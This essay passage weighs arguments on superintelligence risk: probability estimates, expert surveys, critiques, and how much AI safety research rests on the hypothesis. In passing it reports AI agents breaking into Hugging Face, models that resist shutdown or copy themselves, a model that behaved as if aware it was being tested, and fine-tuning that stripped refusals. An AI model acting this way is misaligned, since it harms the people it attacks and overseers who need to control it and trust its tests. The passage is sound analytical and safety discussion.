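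Kasirzadeh's proposal depends on noticing a danger in time, but societies can also prepare to recover from dangers they miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes societal resilience, the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, as an extra layer of defence. It calls current efforts to build resilience "uneven and largely untested". People can build resilience without first settling which hypothesis is right. For example, operators who can restart a power grid by hand would be useful after an attack by criminals or an AI system, although a superintelligence might stop them from restarting it.

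## Why proponents put this risk first

Some precautions, such as manual controls for power grids, help against many dangers, but most safety work has to aim at a particular one. Someone who believes a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe still has to decide how much effort to devote to preventing that rather than other disasters. In the best-known ranking, from *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in ten from unaligned AI, one in thirty from engineered pandemics, and one in a thousand each from nuclear war and climate change. He offered these as rough judgements, but his estimate for AI is about a hundred times his estimate for nuclear war.

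### The reasons for the ranking

Bostrom puts this risk first mainly because of the size of the loss. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later lives. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he supposed that Earth could support a billion people at a time for another billion years. If each person lived for a century, that would make 10^16 future lives, more than a million for every person alive today.

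Proponents also stress that nobody would get a second attempt. People made aircraft and medicines safer largely by learning from failures, and Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that this cannot work when a failure leaves nobody to learn from it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares building a superintelligence to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and nobody can repair it there. Developers can likewise practise on weak AI systems, but no test will have fully reproduced the situation they face with the first system able to escape for good.

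Engineers seldom get anything so complicated right the first time, so this is a reason to expect failure as well as to fear it. The argument is weaker if developers can learn much about stronger systems from the failures of weaker ones, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

The risk's novelty matters because humanity's long record of survival is reassuring only about old dangers. Ord notes that humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes carried a 1% chance of extinction per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion, so the natural risk is almost certainly much lower. There is no such record for AI more capable than people. Russell asks how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves, and nobody has any experience of doing so. The lack of a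 record removes one good reason for thinking the danger is small, though it doesn't show that the danger is great.

Ord and Russell also argued that the world was neglecting the problem. Ord complained that humanity spends more on ice cream each year than on making sure its new technologies don't destroy it. Russell imagined an advanced alien civilisation emailing to announce its arrival in a few decades, and humanity sending back an out-of-office reply. One more researcher probably makes a larger difference to a problem that few people work on.

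That reason is weaker than it was. In *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on the subject, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how the idea has reached policymakers. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction from AI in a speech to the European Parliament in 2023. A year later, Bengio became chair of one of the groups drafting the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But attention from politicians doesn't guarantee useful work.

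The last reason is that a superintelligence could respond to people's defences, whereas an asteroid doesn't change course when someone builds a device to deflect it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to computer security, where a system has to withstand attackers who search for its weakest point. They also compare it to chess against a very strong program. Nobody can predict the program's moves, but it's easy to predict that it will win. The chess comparison assumes a contest between unequal sides, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that such a contest will happen.

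An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be just as large and irreversible a catastrophe. Size and irreversibility might therefore justify ranking superintelligence above biased hiring software, but not above other existential risks. To rank it above those, proponents have to rely mostly on the probability of the catastrophe, and also on the risk's novelty, its neglect, and a superintelligence's ability to adapt to attempts to control it.

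### The expected-loss argument

A common way to compare a small chance of a huge loss with a large chance of a smaller one is to multiply each loss by its probability. The result is the expected loss. For a 1% risk of extinction in a world of 8 billion people, it is:

0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000 deaths

That is roughly the death toll of the Second World War, even without counting people not yet born. The figure is an average over the possible outcomes, in which either everyone would die or nobody would. Bengio reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic, saying that even a 1% chance of such a disaster would be unacceptable.

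The answer depends entirely on the probability.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now |
|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million |
| 1% | 80 million |
| 0.01% | 800,000 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 |

Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year. A 1% risk of extinction means far more expected deaths than that, but a 0.01% risk means fewer. *The AI Risk Spectrum* collects expert estimates of the risk that range from below 0.01% (Turing Award winner Yann LeCun) to above 95% (Yudkowsky).

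Being unsure of the probability is no reason to treat it as low. Someone who thinks 0.01% and 20% are equally likely to be the right figure should use the average, about 10%, nearly all of which comes from the higher number. To conclude that the expected loss is small, a sceptic has to be confident that the high estimates are wrong, rather than just doubt them.

Even when the expected loss is large, the case for funding work on a risk also depends on how much that work would reduce it. Halving a 1% risk would save 40 million lives in expectation, but an expensive research programme that left the risk at 1% would save none. The next million dollars might do more good if spent on a smaller problem with a reliable remedy, such as a disease with a cheap vaccine.

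### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

If future generations count, preventing extinction seems important even when its probability is very low. Bostrom calculated that with 10^16 lives at stake, lowering the risk by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth 100 million lives (10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8). By this reasoning, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk is worth more than preventing almost any ordinary disaster.

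Because of this, many philosophers distrust the reasoning. They illustrate the problem with Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises to use magical powers to save a vast number of people in return. However unlikely you think this is, the stranger can name a number so large that paying seems worthwhile. Any ranking that relies on minute probabilities has the same problem. No evidence could distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe from a one-in-a-trillion chance, yet the expected loss differs by a factor of a thousand.

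Thorstad questions the size of the stakes instead, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity has a constant chance, *r*, of dying out in each century. If a century counts only when humanity survives it, the expected value of the future is:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + ... = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If people removed this century's risk completely but left all later risks unchanged, the total would become *v*/*r*. That is exactly *v*, the value of one century, more than before, however high or low *r* is. Bostrom's enormous figures therefore require the risk to fall soon and stay very low. Ord expects this to happen if humanity gets through its present dangerous period, but that prediction also needs defending.

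Most proponents don't rely on tiny probabilities. Yudkowsky, who coined the term "Pascal's mugging" for arguments that rest on a very small chance of a vast loss, rejects such arguments about AI because he thinks catastrophe is likely. If the probability is a few per cent, the expected loss is enormous even without counting future generations, but it is hard to show that the probability is that high.

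### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Carlsmith's argument has six premises about what will happen by 2070. He estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes feasible to build AI that can plan and outperform people at tasks that confer power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
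| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently powerless | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, which matches his published estimate of about 5%.

Adding ten percentage points to each of Carlsmith's premises, with the last one capped at 100%, raises the result to almost 13%, while subtracting ten points from each lowers it to 1.6%. Nobody could show that 40% is right for the third premise and 50% is wrong, so an eightfold range is about the best precision anyone could hope for. Carlsmith's later figure of more than 10% is compatible with that range. A reader who now considers the first premise nearly certain, given how quickly AI has improved, would get about 8% without changing anything else.

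Yudkowsky objects more generally to estimates with many stages. People seldom give any stage a probability close to 100%, so a longer list tends to produce a lower answer. They may also forget to assume that the earlier stages have happened when they judge a later one. For instance, if AI systems had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest people were bad at controlling them, making the fifth premise more likely. Carlsmith's method allows for this, but it's hard to imagine a world that different and judge it accurately.

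### Survival stories

Carlsmith's list describes how things could go wrong. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from how they could go right. Their four "survival stories" rely on technical limits, a ban, AI with compatible goals, and reliable detection of dangerous systems. They think each story faces a serious difficulty:

- AI is improving quickly, and it might not need to exceed human ability. Millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough.
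- A lasting ban would require agreement among rivals who each have a reason to carry on.
- AI systems and people may compete for resources, and AI systems may object to people's plans to control them.
- Detection would have to keep working for thousands of years.

The last requirement is hard to meet because small risks add up. A 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year becomes a 63% chance over a thousand years. AI could help improve the safeguards, but Cappelen and colleagues expect new AI abilities to sometimes outpace them, and each period when that happens would add to the total risk.

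They use a "Swiss cheese" model, in which each story is a slice with holes and disaster has to pass through every slice. The probability that AI destroys humanity is the chance that the first story fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. They work through the opinions of several imaginary people. Each percentage below is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones fail.

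| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limits | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Compatible goals | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detection | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that optimists need unreasonable confidence to rule out a significant risk. Someone who gives all four stories the same chance has to put each above 68% to get the risk below 1%. But a sceptic doesn't have to give them equal chances. Anyone more than 99% sure that technical limits will hold gets below 1% from that story alone, although that is a bold forecast for the next few thousand years.

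Their totals aren't comparable with Carlsmith's. He asked about the period up to 2070, while they consider thousands of years. They also count humanity as destroyed if its population falls drastically for millennia or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. And they include destruction by terrorists who use AI as well as by AI systems that act on their own. So a 6% chance of doom by their definition implies a lower chance for the superintelligence hypothesis.

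The stories help in choosing between strategies because each supports a different one. If a ban is the best hope, preventing every accident could be a mistake, since accidents might persuade governments to act. Cappelen and colleagues don't recommend letting accidents happen in general, but they want safety advocates to make better use of them. They think an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, AI clearly caused it, and nobody can blame it on an easily fixed fault. The Hugging Face break-in was a weak candidate by these standards. AI agents clearly carried it out, but the damage was limited, and OpenAI could respond by improving its safeguards.

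### What AI researchers estimate

The largest survey on the question is AI Impacts' *Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, but the 2024 results are not out yet. The 2023 round surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals. One question was how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction" or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

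The question doesn't mention superintelligence or loss of control, so people worried about AI-designed viruses or permanent dictatorship could also have given high answers. AI Impacts asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. One cause of extinction can't be more likely than all causes combined, so the wording or the choice of group must have shifted the answers considerably.

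Self-selection is another problem. Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the estimates are too high. Self-selection can have a large effect. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject answered a similar question before the event began, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

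AI researchers are also not necessarily good forecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. They also attributed two-thirds of all catastrophic risk in that case to AI. This supports ranking AI first better than the researcher survey does, because it compares AI with other dangers. But such a catastrophe is much less severe than extinction, and people could cause it by misusing AI.

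Individual researchers became more outspoken in September 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of their estimates alongside Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without specifying a period. His estimate may be closer to Hubinger's than it looks, since a risk of 10% over one decade can be much higher over a century. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, gave no number but spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

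*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The models learned from human writing, including reports of these surveys, so their answers are hardly independent evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports wide disagreement among experts rather than an agreed probability, which is a fair summary of the evidence. When experts disagree this much, a median of 5% records their opinions but doesn't measure the risk.

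Researchers may find it easier to agree about policy than about the risk of extinction. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A person could hold that view because of concerns about jobs or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

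### The case against calculating

Bareis and colleagues object to calculating such probabilities at all. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 results on AI and existential risk. Removing duplicates and papers that barely discussed the subject left 81, and at least two of the three researchers read each one. Many of the papers calculated probabilities or dates. Hardly any considered the chips, investment and politics that advanced AI would depend on. A considerable number linked loss of control to machines becoming conscious, often without explaining how that would happen.

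Bareis and colleagues argue that numbers make speculation seem objective and the people speculating look like experts. Carlsmith's calculation partly supports this, since moderate changes to his inputs move the result from under 2% to almost 13%. Still, the numbers are more useful for finding disagreements than for predicting the future. Anyone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% can point to the premise they dispute, whereas a verdict such as Vold and Harris's "very low" is hard to check.

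Neglecting material conditions is a more serious fault, because shortages of chips or energy could delay or prevent superintelligence. Thorstad's paper on the intelligence explosion was one of the few exceptions Bareis and colleagues found. But they conclude that the predicted catastrophes are speculative "wishful worries" and not plausible enough for policymakers to prioritise. That doesn't follow from a review of 81 papers, because weak papers can defend a true claim, and a paper that relies on machine consciousness is poor evidence about a hypothesis that doesn't need it.

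The search of academic journals also largely missed the books by Bostrom and Russell and the reports, such as Carlsmith's, that contain much of the best-known case for the hypothesis. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't cover every publication or view. Their search was too early to include the 2026 evidence about how AI agents behave.

### Power in anyone's hands

Michael Nielsen, a physicist and science writer, agrees that superintelligence is an existential risk but thinks people focus too much on whether it would go rogue. He argues in a 2025 essay that the basic danger is the power it would give to whoever or whatever used it.

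In Nielsen's main example, a member of a doomsday cult asks a superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola, and the system does exactly what its user asks. Aum Shinrikyo, a real Japanese cult that attracted more than 10,000 recruits, tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s with chemical and biological weapons and killed dozens of people. Nielsen worries that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

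Developers can train a system to refuse harmful requests, but Nielsen doubts that this would protect people for long. The biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful with pandemic agents. Armies and open-source developers may not want the restrictions at all. Nielsen also draws on Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that there may be a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity. Nobody knows of such a "recipe for ruin", but a superintelligence that sped up science might find one centuries sooner than people would.

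People who find a rogue superintelligence implausible often dismiss existential risk from AI altogether, which Nielsen considers a mistake. He also concludes that alignment research may increase the danger, because it makes AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised some good objections to the essay. One replied that developers could align a superintelligence so that it avoids creating technologies that human institutions can't handle. The same reader added that a rogue AI might not need a recipe for ruin, since AI systems that ran enough robots and infrastructure could cut people off from basic necessities. Another thought that only an aligned superintelligence could provide a lasting defence and that other measures would only buy time.

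If Nielsen is right, superintelligence might deserve first place among AI risks even if the superintelligence hypothesis is false. But he goes too far when he says that escape from control isn't fundamental. Governments could limit who uses an obedient system and screen orders for the genetic material needed to make a virus. Limiting users would do little, though, about a system that no longer obeyed any of them. People would need to solve both misuse and loss of control, and solving one wouldn't guarantee solving the other.

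### Distraction from present harms

Other critics object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) cites Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI researcher who questioned in June 2023 how much attention such worries deserve. In *AI and the Falling Sky* (2024), the bioethicist Nancy Jecker and colleagues warn against considering existential risk in isolation and discuss the ethical concerns people neglect when they focus on it. Bareis and colleagues add that politicians and the public have limited attention, so focusing on one possible future leaves less for other futures and present problems.

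This is an objection to ranking the risk first, and it requires evidence that concern about extinction reduces concern about other harms. It wouldn't show that the hypothesis is false, since a real danger can still distract people from another one.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three online experiments with 10,800 people that looked for that effect. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about the immediate harms to begin with.

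These results count strongly against the simplest version of the charge, that hearing about extinction makes the public forget everything else. They don't settle whether it distracts the people who allocate money or write laws. Legislatures have limited time, and a grant that funds research on superintelligence can't also fund research on discrimination. Bareis and colleagues mention California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harms from advanced models, which the governor vetoed. Critics said that proposals like it steered American policy debate away from immediate threats and towards speculative ones. To test that, researchers would have to compare what legislators and funders did with what they would otherwise have done, which is much harder than measuring the effect of a headline.

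## How much AI safety research rests on the hypothesis

A hypothesis can be central to a field because most of the papers are about it, because it motivates the researchers, or because the work would lose its value if the hypothesis were false. One of these can be true without the others. For example, an engineer who studies bridges out of a fear of earthquakes may design bridges that are also better in places without earthquakes.

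The superintelligence hypothesis motivated many of the people and organisations that built AI safety research. But few peer-reviewed papers discuss it directly, and most of the technical work would be worth doing even if the hypothesis were false.

### Why people do the work

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) collected statements of purpose from around the field in *What Is AI Safety?*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, argued that a system whose objectives don't fully capture people's real ones will probably have "incentives that catastrophically conflict with what we actually want". It concluded that research on aligning future systems should start early. The founders of the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss technical work, created it mainly because they thought misaligned AI might be the greatest risk civilisation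 has ever faced. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, began an introduction to the subject with the worry that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth.

Other researchers have described the field more broadly. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and colleagues, set much of the early technical agenda. It discusses "unintended and harmful behavior" caused by the poor design of real-world AI, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, from UC Berkeley, Google and OpenAI, took a middle position, defining safety research as work that makes machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare but extreme ones.

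Companies' public commitments tend to describe the conditions under which they would stop, without naming a particular disaster. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from the office of US senator Bernie Sanders, quotes several. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would "halt further development" if its technology passed the point where the company could operate it safely. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. Unlike MIRI's statement, these promises don't depend on a prediction about the goals of future AI, since a model that helped amateurs make viruses could also outpace a company's safeguards. Sanders's office complains that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour them.

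Harding and Kirk-Giannini chose their examples to show that the field often defines itself by catastrophe, so the examples don't measure how common each motive is. But they come from some of the field's best-known organisations and researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also cite a study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who found that members of the AI safety community are generally interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events, so interviews would probably give a similar picture.

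### What the papers are about

The published research looks very different. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) surveyed mainly peer-reviewed papers to find out which risks the papers address. Kasirzadeh is the philosopher who proposed the accumulative hypothesis.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two large academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning whose title, abstract or keywords included a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The papers also had to mention some stage in the life of an AI system, such as design or deployment. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and produced 2,666 unique papers. They found another 117 by following citations from 11 influential papers. They then excluded papers that weren't mainly about AI, gave no clear reason for making AI safe, or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383 papers.

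They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types, listed here from most to least frequent.

| Type of risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | Mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data cause mistakes |
| Lack of monitoring | People can't tell how a system works or whether it is violating privacy or other principles |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system needs to do, or design it badly |
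| Lack of control enforcement | The system's goals don't match human preferences, or it is unsafe in its wider setting |
| Unsafe exploration | A system that learns by trial and error does something harmful while learning |
| Adversarial attacks | Someone tampers with the training data or designs inputs to fool the system |
| Non-stationary distributions | Conditions change until they no longer resemble the training data |
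| Undesirable behaviour | An agent changes its own code, tampers with its reward or resists correction |

Papers about superintelligence make up only part of the last and smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that the breadth of the research challenges the common association of AI safety with existential risk. They see AI safety research as a continuation of older safety work in fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

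However, research can be relevant to the hypothesis without mentioning superintelligence. The "lack of control enforcement" group, the fourth largest of the eight, includes work on AI goals that don't match human preferences and on mesa-optimization, in which training produces a system that does its own optimizing, possibly for a different goal. Both problems are important to the case for the hypothesis.

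The choice of search terms also matters. Machine learning researchers commonly call a method "robust" if it copes well with bad data, which helps to explain why noise and outliers came first. Many of the papers deal with older ways of sorting data into categories, such as support vector machines and random forests. Their authors wanted reliable software, but some may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers.

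The review's main limitation is that it leaves out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and all forum posts. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge this, and they call LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum central platforms for some of the communities that discuss AI safety. The omission almost certainly makes the hypothesis look less prominent than it is, because much of the work on superintelligence appears in preprints and forum posts. The cut-off date has a similar effect. It came less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, long before AI agents began breaking into other companies' computers. Even a new search of the same databases might miss much of the best recent evidence, because METR, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute published their 2026 investigations as their own reports.

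The review therefore shows that a large body of research on making AI reliable has little to do with superintelligence. It doesn't show how many people who call themselves AI safety researchers are motivated by the hypothesis, or how much of the field's money funds work on it. The review counts a paper on noisy data and a paper on containing a superintelligence equally, regardless of how much each cost.

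Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also describe three costs of equating AI safety with existential risk:

- It may exclude researchers who want to make AI safe but approach the subject differently.
- The public may wrongly conclude that the field deals only with existential scenarios.
- People who doubt the predictions of catastrophe may resist safety measures.

A count of papers can't show whether any of this happens, but the third harm is easy to imagine and could be serious. Strict isolation during hacking tests would have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in, and it makes sense whether or not superintelligence is coming. If a company's managers hear about isolation only as a defence against extinction, the sceptics among them may decide it isn't worth the money. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't want researchers to stop studying existential risk, which they call a significant area of research and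 policy debate.

### What would survive if the hypothesis were false

Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say its central questions appear "largely agnostic to the kinds of risks to which they are applied". The table, an original comparison, pairs each main line of research with the part of the hypothesis it addresses.

| Research | Assumption it addresses | Value if the hypothesis is false |
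|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | AI's goals differ from people's | High: users want systems that do what they ask |
| Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | People can't control such systems | Fairly high: AI already produces work that is hard to check |
| Interpretability | A system could hide bad goals | High: it can also reveal errors and bias |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | AI gains the skills it would need to take control | High: people can misuse the same skills |
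| Theory of power-seeking | Capable agents pursue their goals by harmful means | Low, though it might still help to explain some misbehaviour |
| Permanent limits on development | The whole hypothesis | Low, unless misuse alone justifies them |

Oversight research is an example of work that serves two purposes. Developers train models partly by having people judge their answers, which gets harder as the answers improve. In a method called debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another AI system, often a copy of itself, and a person decides which side won. Researchers hope that people can judge the argument even when they couldn't judge the answer on their own.

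Testing such a method is difficult because someone has to know whether it produced the right result. Ajeya Cotra proposed a solution called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor uses the method to try to get good work out of the model, and the expert checks the result. For example, a person with no medical training might supervise a model that answers medical questions, and a doctor would mark the answers.

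This is useful today for anyone who relies on AI in a subject they don't know well. But no human could serve as the expert if the model were a superintelligence. Researchers would have to assume that a method that helps amateurs supervise today's models would also help experts supervise a model far more capable than they are. Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that most research on existing systems helps with future ones only if the two are similar enough. Discoveries about the inner workings of today's models might not apply to a different design.

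That assumption is a bigger problem for people who accept the hypothesis than for people who reject it. If the assumption is wrong, the research will still have improved current AI but won't protect anyone from a superintelligence.

Interpretability, the study of how a model turns inputs into outputs, is also useful whether or not the hypothesis is true. Researchers would probably have to look inside a system to catch it preparing a treacherous turn. The same methods can show whether a program that approves loans relies on race, even if its decisions look fair.

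Testing AI models already poses practical problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes how Apollo Research evaluated Claude 4.6 for Anthropic. The model's outputs referred to being tested so often that Apollo decided the results were not reliable evidence of alignment. Concern about products that behave differently under test does not depend on a theory of superintelligence. Volkswagen, for example, drew objections for selling cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

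Dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether a model could do things such as attack computer networks or help someone make a weapon. Casper and Mindermann cite research in which leading models surpassed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. That is alarming even if the only danger is a person with bad intentions. Tests of whether an agent can copy itself to other computers or avoid shutdown are more closely tied to the hypothesis, but they would also be useful to a company that just wants to be able to stop its own agents.

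The superintelligence hypothesis probably affects how much research is done in each area more than which areas are studied. If everyone became convinced that it was false, researchers would still study most of the same subjects, but funders would have good reason to move money from the oversight of vastly superhuman systems to misuse, fraud or bias.

### What should count as AI safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against defining AI safety as exclusively or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems, a view they call the Catastrophic Conception. They prefer the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce any harm from the development or deployment of AI. An audit of a biased hiring program would then count as AI safety research as much as a study of shutdown resistance. They also reject a definition based on the methods of safety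 engineering, because it would exclude theoretical work such as research on instrumental convergence.

They think a good definition should explain what the field's typical projects have in common and help to reduce harm. They argue that the Catastrophic Conception explains the field poorly because it leaves out much of the everyday work on existing models and hides connections between problems. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because their training text contained both. They also consider the definition arbitrary, since two teams could run nearly the same experiment, but only the team that described it as a step towards controlling future AI would be doing "safety" research.

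They compare a research community that ranks projects purely by how much harm each would prevent with one that considers only catastrophes. They argue that the first would reduce harm more because it never rules out a useful project in advance. They add that a narrow definition of safety may help companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

The argument about explanation is convincing, but the comparison of communities is less so. A community that always chose the most useful projects would do better than one whose choices were restricted, but no real community can do that. Specialisation also has advantages. Hospitals have separate heart and cancer departments even though all their doctors want to reduce illness.

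Harding and Kirk-Giannini anticipate the worry that a broader field would neglect catastrophes. They reply that work on catastrophes would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it wouldn't. Whether that suspicion is right depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is and how much research can reduce the risk. Under their definition, people would therefore still argue about the hypothesis, but when dividing up the budget rather than when deciding who belongs to the field.

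Their practical proposals don't depend on settling this question. They want research on social and catastrophic harms to appear at the same conferences, AI companies to stop separating ethics teams from safety teams, and funders to consider projects that don't mention catastrophe.

A broad definition of "safety" also has dangers. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) argues that the word's meaning has been expanding in the way the psychologist Nick Haslam described for words such as "bullying". In the 1970s, researchers used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. It later came to include milder acts (vertical creep, in Haslam's terms) and new kinds of behaviour such as online abuse (horizontal creep).

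Fearnley and Habli start from a common engineering definition, under which a system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI, "safety" has expanded to include milder harms, such as effects on users' emotional wellbeing, and other kinds of problem, such as unjust social structures and existential risk. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI Safety Summit stretched the word to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine a workplace safety agency that also had to prevent discrimination and help workers who had been laid off.

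Fearnley and Habli think a broader meaning of "safety" can encourage developers to consider more kinds of harm and to specify which ones they have dealt with. They don't claim that the meaning is already too broad, but they warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word could become useless in practice. Such a broad meaning could also help companies present ordinary improvements in their models as progress on safety.

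Fearnley and Habli treat the hypothesis as a new safety concern, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini write that the Catastrophic Conception is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Both can be right, because engineers were using the word "safety" long before anyone applied it to AI. Treating human extinction as a new category of harm is still odd, since killing everyone harms human health. Fearnley and Habli's better reason for a new category is that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency, which is different from physical injury. A future in which people were healthy but permanently powerless would pass many traditional safety tests.

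### The Singapore Consensus

Research agendas also indicate how central the hypothesis is. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which was published in July after a meeting in May. They included academics, government officials, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei.

Loss of control is one of seven policy areas in the document. The others are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, child safety, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, and models that anyone can download. Counting headings is a crude measure, but it suggests that a broad group of experts considers loss of control a major subject rather than the centre of the field.

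Casper and Mindermann, two of the lead writers, divide the assessment of this risk into capabilities and propensities. The capabilities include evading oversight, persuading people, acquiring money or computing power, hacking, and doing AI research. Propensities concern how often a system uses these capabilities and why. An agent that could copy itself to another company's servers but never did so would have the capability without the propensity.

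They call this kind of assessment "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Experiments have tested separate components of a loss of control, such as self-copying and resistance to shutdown, and Casper and Mindermann write that current capabilities are not sufficient for a full loss of control. Even a system that had every component might not be able to combine them, just as a person who can pick locks, drive fast and open safes might still be unable to rob a bank.

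Much of what worries Casper and Mindermann doesn't require superintelligence. People might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, and some agents can already earn cryptocurrency to pay their running costs. The two report credible fears that such systems could soon spread across the internet like an invasive species. They also worry about the gradual loss of human influence over institutions, which Kulveit and colleagues describe.

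Their research priorities are similarly broad, and someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could support nearly all of them. Companies now use AI to supervise other AI, so the document calls for ways to verify that the supervising AI is trustworthy. It also recommends keeping models' written reasoning honest and readable, agreeing on clear red lines, and measuring how far AI has automated AI research.

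### A proposed ban

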